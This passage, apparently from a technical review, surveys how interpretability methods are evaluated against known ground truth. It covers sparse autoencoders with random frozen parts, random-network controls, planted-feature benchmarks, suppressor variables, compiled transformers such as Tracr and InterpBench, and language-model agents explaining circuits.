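Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

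In the easier setting, where every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in the dictionary, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle).

In the other setting, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they do in real activations. The most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. The SAEs found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

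The feature frequencies may explain why the reconstructions were still good. By a rough calculation, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activations, so an SAE can eliminate most of its error by learning these and approximating the rest. Explained variance did not distinguish a dictionary with 7% of the true features from one with 43%.

The synthetic features in this test were independent, whereas real features are probably correlated. But Korznikov and colleagues report a similar pattern on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with more structured correlations. It is less clear whether TopK's advantage holds in real models, because its scores there were also close to those of SAEs with random parts.

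### SAEs with parts frozen at random

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted designs:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, so each feature responds to a random pattern. The SAE learns only the thresholds for activity and the directions.
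- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If the usual scores measure whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the model's real features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher than the controls. The main experiments used the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Probing measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as positive sentiment. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

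| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports three results close to those of the fully trained SAE. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.87 against 0.90 for labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and the Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. No single restricted design came close on every measure.

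Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, with three training runs for each SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's claim that SAEs with parts fixed at random "match" fully trained ones is therefore a little too strong, but the gaps are small given how much is fixed.

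Some of the near-ties are also less informative than they seem. The editing score averages success in changing the target and success in leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second, so it would score about 0.5. At the later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The result at the middle layer of Gemma is more informative because both scores are well above 0.5.

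The label scores also need careful interpretation. A label predicts when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The Soft-Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder, so it is not very surprising that its features were easy to label. The Frozen Encoder is a stricter control here, and only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7. That is still a large share for patterns chosen at random, but it is smaller than the share with full training.

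One could also object that the Soft-Frozen Decoder is not really random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. But a direction can move partway towards a feature. If it starts at right angles to the feature, as random directions nearly do in 2,304 dimensions, it can stop at

d = 0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (true feature)

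and have a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. That might be enough for many purposes. However, Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lowers this ceiling to about 0.31. Editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64, so partial learning of this kind probably explains little of the result.

They suggest that chance explains the probing scores instead, since some of tens of thousands of features will line up with almost any concept. They present the study as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three frozen versions. A large advantage over these versions would be better evidence than a high score alone.

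Fully trained SAEs can also get similar scores with different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet reconstruction and probing results were already close to the larger run's at 5 million tokens, and label scores did not reliably improve with more data. Someone reading the labels from one of these SAEs would see mostly features that the other lacked, and the scores would give little indication of the difference.

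### What a random network contains

All these controls assume that a random network has nothing in it to find, which is not quite true. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most of z is zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

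The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is a sparse combination of the same features. Text already has this sparse structure, since each word is rare and has its own vector. A random network scrambles the vectors but preserves much of the information about which word is present. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect matters more.

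A label such as "active on the word 'river'" may accurately describe a feature in a random network. If so, its high score is correct, but the score is not evidence that the feature came from training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measured how much geographic information probes could find in a language model when its layers were randomised. Probes are small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Using only the embeddings of a small Pythia model, they predicted the latitude and longitude of named places with an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). After the embeddings passed through randomised layers, this fell only to about 0.38. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. But a researcher who compared the results only with guessing would have credited the trained layers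 with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

The results for BERT were weaker. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. For the sentiment of film reviews, every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random copies. The random copies also did well because words such as "awful" reveal much of the sentiment at the input, and random layers do not destroy that information. The result therefore does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

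Whether a random network is a fair control therefore depends on the claim. If researchers claim that an activation contains certain information, finding the same information in a random network does not refute them. If they claim that the trained layers computed it, they should randomise those layers and keep the embeddings, as in the geography experiment. To check that a labelling procedure does not invent patterns, they need something like Heap and colleagues' stricter control, which uses new noise for every token.

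The kind of data also matters. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the input the way words are. If so, a random network has less sparse structure to pass on from its input, and a trained network's advantage over it is better evidence that training added something, though we can't tell what was added from the size of the advantage.

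## Known answers planted in the data

Researchers can use a network with random weights to catch a method that finds things that are not there. To test whether a method finds what is there, they need a trained network that they know relies on a particular feature. They usually create one by planting the feature in the training data. They make a watermark, a pasted object or a bird's beak decide the label, train a model, and check whether a feature attribution method attributes the model's output to the planted feature.

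### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers call both planted features and the human annotations discussed earlier "ground truth". An online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes the two by origin. Comparing an explanation with the reason for a label can measure faithfulness if the process that generated the data fixes a single reason for each label. The comparison measures plausibility if the reason comes from human judgement, as in ERASER, a collection of language tasks in which people highlighted the words that justify an answer.

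These annotations reflect human expectations, and they can also be easy to match by accident. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that a method that always points to the centre of the picture does well at the Pointing Game. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, report that scores against human annotations do not correlate with how much a method helps people make decisions.

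### How to plant an answer

Suppose researchers add a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer. A model trained on these images might use the watermark, but it might also recognise the tumours and ignore the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by first breaking the link between the original picture and its label. Their procedure for photographs of birds was roughly as follows:

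1. Take photographs of two species.
2. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the label is a coin toss, so nothing about the bird can predict it.
3. Alter the photographs that now have one of the two labels, for example with a watermark or a blur, and leave the others alone.
4. Train a network and check that its accuracy is higher than it could be without the alteration.
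5. Measure what share of the heat map's total score falls inside the altered region.

Without the alteration, expected accuracy is at most the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50% for a coin toss. In that case, the probability of scoring 95% on 200 test photographs by luck is below 10⁻⁴³. High accuracy therefore proves that the network uses the alteration. If the rest of the photograph still predicts the label, high accuracy doesn't prove this, and researchers have to add or remove the alteration and see whether the network's answers change.

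Zhou and colleagues define the correct region as every place where any of the alterations could appear, because a network can also rely on an alteration's absence. For example, if positive pictures have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom edge, a network can use only the top edge and answer "negative" when there is no watermark there. A heat map that highlights the empty top edge would then be right.

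They trained 100 networks this way and tested five heat-map methods on the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of each map's score should have fallen inside the region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its score inside regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would average 40%. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better than the absence of one.

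For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their network predicted over 97% of the labels correctly, which it could only do by using these words. Its attention weights determine how much each position in the text contributes to the network's summary of the review. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

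The network's design may partly explain this result. It mixes each word's vector with its context before it applies attention, so information about an article may also be available at the neighbouring words. Attention could then accurately show where the network got its information and still mislead anyone who treats it as a list of the words that mattered. Attention was also unstable. In a variant of the experiment, one network's attention fell neatly on the decisive articles, but the pattern did not persist when the researchers repeated the training ten times.

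### Benchmarks that rank the methods differently

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, or BAM, Yang and Kim pasted cut-out objects into photographs of scenes. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures of each combination. Besides the object and scene classifiers described earlier, they trained ten scene classifiers on different versions of the data. A dog appeared in every picture of one scene class in the first version, two classes in the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog is more useful for identifying the scene when fewer classes contain it.

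Zhou and colleagues object that a scene classifier could ignore the dog even then, because the scene alone predicts the label. That is true of the data, but Yang and Kim had also tested the models. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When seven or more classes contained dogs, removing it made almost no difference. The intervention therefore showed that the planted feature affected the first model's predictions, which the design of the data alone could not show.

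Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the model's score for any class. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did reasonably well on this test. Most of the other methods gave the region a much higher importance score after the dog was added in more than 80% of pictures. Grad-CAM also did well at distinguishing the object classifier from the scene classifier, while the plain gradient did poorly.

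Arras and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view of Grad-CAM. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones about 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each showing three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A simple question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", concerns one object, and the program that drew the picture also supplies that object's exact outline. The network they explained answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For each heat map, they measured how much of the total score fell inside the outline, as a share.

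| Method | All simple questions | Questions about large objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The size of the object probably explains much of Grad-CAM's reversal. Its maps are coarse and spill over the edges of small objects. BAM's objects were a third to a half the size of the scene, and its tests compared average scores in the same region across models or pictures, so the spillover had little effect on the results. The type of network may matter too, since Grad-CAM averages over positions and this network has to pick out one object among several.

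These are also best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the benchmark itself. Someone explaining an ordinary model can't do this, because the correct explanation isn't known. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when its baseline was an all-zero image, as its inventors used.

The evidence that the network used only the target object is weaker than BAM's. Arras and colleagues argue that a question about an object's colour can only be answered from the object, and they found similar heat-map scores when they kept only these questions. To answer them, the network must use the object, but it could use other pixels as well. Heat maps are poor evidence that it does not, because the benchmark is supposed to test them.

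In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured importance directly on the model. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. They could then redraw a bird without its beak and record how far the model's score for the species fell. The training data included birds with missing parts, so an incomplete bird was an ordinary input, unlike a photograph with a grey square over it.

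They tested 24 combinations of model and method. The methods were fairly good at finding which parts mattered, but all were weak at ranking them by importance. The order of the methods also changed from one network design to another. BagNet, whose maps people struggled to use in the earlier experiments, scored highest overall. ProtoPNet matched patches of the test pictures with patches from training, but only 510 of 1,000 matches involved the same part of the bird. About a quarter of the patches in the test pictures did not touch any part.

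### Signals that nobody has pointed out

These experiments all test whether a heat map marks a feature that the evaluator already has in mind, but a developer worried about shortcuts usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breed images, with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as the planted signal.

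They compared each heat map with a mask that marked only the signal, on a scale where 1 means identical. They did this for models that relied on the signal and for normal models that did not. The results for the tag on pictures of dogs were:

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
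| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Areas where both the map and the mask are blank probably raise all of these scores, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the scores themselves. That difference is small for every method, and for the plain gradient it has the wrong sign. A developer who saw the tag highlighted on a map would have learned very little about whether the model used it. The difference was somewhat larger for X-rays of hands, for example 0.65 against 0.56 for the plain gradient.

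Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a model that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Even when the researchers told people about possible signals, the median fell below 3 only with TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen.

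*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success. Explanations of a faulty model can differ measurably from those of a sound one without showing what the fault is, and a developer with one suspect model may have no sound one for comparison.

### When the model solves the task another way

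The main weakness of planted benchmarks is that a model may not rely on the feature planted in the data. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the label. The earlier work had concluded that a correct explanation should mark only the background, but Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on the dataset could do well using the background, the animal, or both. Scoring explanations against the background alone might therefore penalise a faithful one.

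FunnyBirds has the same difficulty. Its parts allow 2,592 combinations but the dataset uses only 50, so a few parts are often enough to identify a species, and more than one set of parts may be sufficient. One of its tests therefore compares an explanation with the sufficient set it matches best. This is lenient, since the explanation may match a set that the model does not use.

Random labels leave the watermark as the network's only usable clue, but most networks people want to explain combine many clues. When Zhou and colleagues made the bird a useful clue as well, they could no longer say exactly how much credit the watermark should get. With r = 0.8 and a nearly perfect model, one standard way of dividing the credit gives the watermark at least 70%, and any share above that is acceptable.

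Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have planted known answers in more kinds of data, but many still take the correct answer from the data. The software in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) hides a telltale shape at a known place in a time series and records that place as the correct answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) draws circles, squares and triangles on pages from *Where's Waldo?* and assumes that the model uses the shapes to decide, which is reasonable but unproven.

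The gap between the rule that produced the labels and what the network learned can be easier to see in tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates data with 20 features, 15 of which are pure noise in one dataset. It calculates the correct attributions from the labeling rule, then scores methods only on the test cases that the trained network classified correctly, about 84% to 92% of the total. But a network can classify a case correctly without following the rule. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa deliberately selects 11 datasets, ranging from the one on which a standard model performed worst to the one on which it performed best. The model has presumably not learned the rule well on the hardest of these, so a faithful explanation should differ from the known answers.

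*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) takes the opposite view and defines the correct explanation by what influences the model's prediction, even if the model has learned something spurious. It extends the FunnyBirds approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in the nine widely used methods it tested. This definition gives a better answer key for faithfulness, but the key depends on the choice to remove one component at a time. That choice would again give both words an importance of zero under the spam filter's "or" rule, and a method that removes components in the same way would get a perfect score by construction.

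### An uninformative input that the best model needs

The choice between the data and the model matters even when the model is perfect. Suppose a sensor above the part of the brain where a patient's seizures start records the seizure signal z plus some interference d. A second sensor, over an unaffected region, records only the interference:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

If z and d are independent, the second sensor alone provides no information about seizures. But the best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to cancel noise in another input.

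The model relies on x₂. If the sensors read 8 and 5, the model outputs 3, but if the second reading were 6, it would output 2. Losing the second sensor would also make z harder to predict. If z and d have equal variance, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone leaves half the variance of z unexplained.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that an explanation should not give x₂ credit. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the target, so any credit for x₂ is a false positive. Many popular methods do badly by this standard. The concern is that a doctor who sees both sensors highlighted may think the unaffected region is involved in the seizures. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can have no effect on the target in the real world, so an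 explanation that recommends changing it would be useless to someone who wants a different outcome.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a remedy for linear models that Haufe and others had proposed. Instead of the model's weights, which are 1 and −1 here, it uses each input's covariance with the model's output:

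Cov(x₁, x₁ − x₂) = Cov(z + d, z) = Var(z)

Cov(x₂, x₁ − x₂) = Cov(d, z) = 0

All the credit now goes to x₁. The second line also shows why the dispute is confusing. In the data, x₂ is independent even of the model's own output, because x₁ always contains the same interference and the two cancel. Only an experiment that changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed can show that the model uses x₂.

By the definition that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adopt, and by the meaning of faithfulness used here, x₂ deserves credit because changing it changes the prediction. An explanation that leaves out x₂ would give an engineer no reason to expect wrong predictions when the second sensor breaks. Haufe and Wilming's standard instead concerns what the inputs reveal about seizures. That is worth asking, but a faithful explanation of a model is not enough to answer it, as Oh and Jin argued about proteins and disease.

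The example also shows that one of Zhou and colleagues' requirements does not always hold. They propose adding features that are independent of the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen pictures, and expecting a good model's explanations to assign them no importance, since relying on such features can only hurt performance. That reasoning holds for the border, which is unrelated to everything else in the picture, but not for x₂, which improves the prediction even though it is independent of the target.

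Gjølbye and colleagues extended the covariance approach to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal, and reported that it consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS. This benchmark hides shapes like Tetris pieces in noisy images and counts only the shape's pixels as correct. In one version the noise is smooth, so nearby background pixels share noise with the shape, and a good model can use them to cancel that noise. A method that accurately marks these background pixels as used by the model loses points. PatternLocal's high score is therefore good evidence that it finds pixels related to the target, but does not show that it is more faithful to the model.

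A heat map makes the conflict hard to avoid because it has only one number for x₂. A sentence could give the doctor and the engineer the information each needs by stating that the model subtracts the second sensor's reading to remove interference, and that this reading is unrelated to seizures.

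## Networks built so that the mechanism is known

Researchers who plant a watermark in their training data can find out which part of a picture a network uses, but not the steps it takes to turn pixels into an answer. To test explanations of those steps, such as circuits, they need a system whose workings they already know in full.

### A microprocessor as a test subject

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the computer chip that ran the Apple I and the Atari game console. Engineers understand every part of this chip. Another team had photographed it under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulation that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

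Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games, so a researcher might report a "Donkey Kong transistor". That label would be false even though the experimental results are correct, because transistors carry out small steps, such as part of adding two bits, and a step can matter to one game without having anything to do with that game in particular. Removing the "sentiment neuron" showed that its label was misleading, but the same method can also suggest misleading labels, as it does here.

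Other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show as examples is directly related to brightness, and they suspect the pattern reflects differences between stages of the game. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the registers, which store values, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For the game Pitfall, it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers.

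Jonas and Kording did not score these methods numerically, so the verdict depends on what they count as understanding. They admit that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of loading a game. They also accept that a brain is not a processor and that generalising from one to the other requires care. But many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can change any part of it.

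### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can start from an explanation and build a neural network to match it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, and each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately.

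One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

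Tracr builds a graph of these operations and works out which values each can take. It turns the first line into an MLP, because that line treats each position separately, and the other two into an attention head, because they combine positions. It then arranges these parts into layers in the right order, reserves separate dimensions of the vector for each variable, and writes out the weights. The network uses 14 numbers per position, of which twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer.

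For the text "x a c x", the network computes the following:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After the first MLP (`is_x`) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second attention layer (`frac_prevs`) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, the attention head gives each of the four tokens a weight of about 1/4, so it outputs (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Because attention and MLP layers have to alternate, the network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. A method for finding circuits should therefore return only the first MLP and the second attention head.

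Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, so anyone who knows which dimension is which can read the computation directly from the activations. Ordinary networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a compression of the vectors into fewer dimensions. The counting network still worked with 6 numbers per position instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, where the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

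### Training a network to keep a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a transformer to have more natural weights while keeping the known circuit. They assign each step of a compiled program to a part of the new transformer. During training, they replace a part's activations on one input with its activations on another, and make the same replacement at the corresponding step of the compiled program. The transformer is trained to match the program's output after these replacements.

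For example, if the counting program runs on "x a c x" but `is_x` is replaced with its values for "a x c a" (0, 1, 0, 0), the program outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the network's first MLP computes `is_x`, replacing its activations in the same way should make the network output the same numbers.

This procedure has a loophole, because it never tests the parts of the network outside the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained this way did use those parts, so the intended circuit was not the whole mechanism. They therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they replaced activations outside the circuit:

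total loss = error in normal use + error after swaps inside the circuit + w × error after swaps outside it

InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The main networks were trained until they passed both kinds of swap test 100% of the time on held-out data. The weight w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

The new weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, but the known circuit is less certain than in a compiled network. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components inside the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, components outside it did too. They note that this could mean the circuits are not entirely true, but also that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable. The choice of replacement values, which can decide whether a proposed circuit passes a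 test, also affects how far we can trust the known circuit as ground truth.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain how three of them work. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the result. This is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once, by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient:

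score = (activation on the original input − activation on an altered input) × gradient

This estimate can fail badly when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals an activation up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. The altered input lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. A variant called EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the actual drop in output.

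The results fit this reasoning. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did best, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits found by people, had found little difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients, and conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, but 16 networks may be too few to reveal a difference.

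They also noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on gradients, so part of the ranking may reflect how they made the networks.

### Agents that explain a known circuit

To explain a circuit, someone has to find it and then work out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the second step. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of the InterpBench circuits. The researchers traced each of the circuits' 163 components to the line of the program it implements, wrote a short description of its role and assigned it to one of five categories.

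An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal, with up to three attempts. Two language models then score how well its descriptions agree with the correct ones, and the lower score counts. This scoring doesn't require knowledge of how the network works. On a sample that people also scored, the models' scores mostly agreed with the human ones.

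| Model | Correct category | Quality of description | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are in one category and an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best agents lost about 40% of the available credit on them. Stronger models released since then would probably do better, especially at writing code that runs.

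Most of the agents' first ideas were reasonable. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' proposals almost always followed from what they had observed. The agents had more trouble testing their ideas. Many programs crashed because of ordinary bugs, such as arrays of the wrong shape or miscounted positions. Other tests ran but did not address the whole claim. In a network that flags spam keywords, one agent proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens, but the MLP actually detects keywords one token at a time. The agent planned to interfere with the MLP and see whether performance fell. Performance would fall whether or not the MLP combined anything, so the test could not have revealed the mistake.

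Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, only observed activations in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in the other 4. It still identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as the agent that had to run tests. Someone who saw only its conclusions could not have told which ones were based on an experiment. Its categories and descriptions of components were worse than the other agent's, but only an answer key that covers components could show this.

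### Known directions for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench networks each do one small task, so they have too few features for a useful test of SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates activations directly, without a network. It uses 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal. Each activation is a sum of about 34 of these directions at varying strengths.

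Korznikov and colleagues used independent features in their first test. Here, by contrast, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and each feature has up to four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. For example, a tree might run from "animal" to "dog" and "bird", and from "dog" to "golden retriever". Other features tend to occur together, and some are far more common than others.

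Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 directions, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer directions than there are true features. To score an SAE, they pair each learned direction w with a different true direction d, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity:

recovery = average of |w · d| over the 4,096 pairs

All directions have length 1, so a perfect match counts as 1. Each true direction can belong to only one pair, so an SAE gets no extra credit for learning "dog" twice. A second score, F1, measures whether each learned feature is active at the right times and penalises both false alarms and misses.

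No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct activations without the rest, did best on both scores, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one after another, had the best reconstructions but recovered features poorly, so a developer who selected SAEs by reconstruction alone would have chosen the wrong design. When the researchers packed the directions more tightly, these SAEs reconstructed activations even better but recovered features less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions.

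Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, with the correct answers as labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs failed to separate it out.

### Testing the scores against the truth

Nobody can calculate these recovery scores for a real language model, so researchers use proxy metrics, many of them from the SAEBench collection. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks some of these metrics on SynthSAEBench, where the ground truth is known. The test included 35 trained SAEs of five designs, three deliberately spoiled versions of one SAE with randomised weights or shuffled directions, and a perfect "oracle" that used the true directions and strengths.

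Three of the metrics could be adapted to artificial data:

- **Sparse probing** measures how well a classifier can identify a concept from a few of the SAE's features.
- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male, because they always occurred together in its training data. Researchers switch off the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept and measure how much of the confusion disappears.
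- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** uses a separate classifier for each of several related concepts. Researchers switch off the features that matter most to one classifier and measure how much more it suffers than the others.

Chanin measured the correlation between each metric's ranking of the SAEs and their ranking by true recovery. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

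| Metric | Features used or switched off | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing, combined concepts | 16 | +0.82 |
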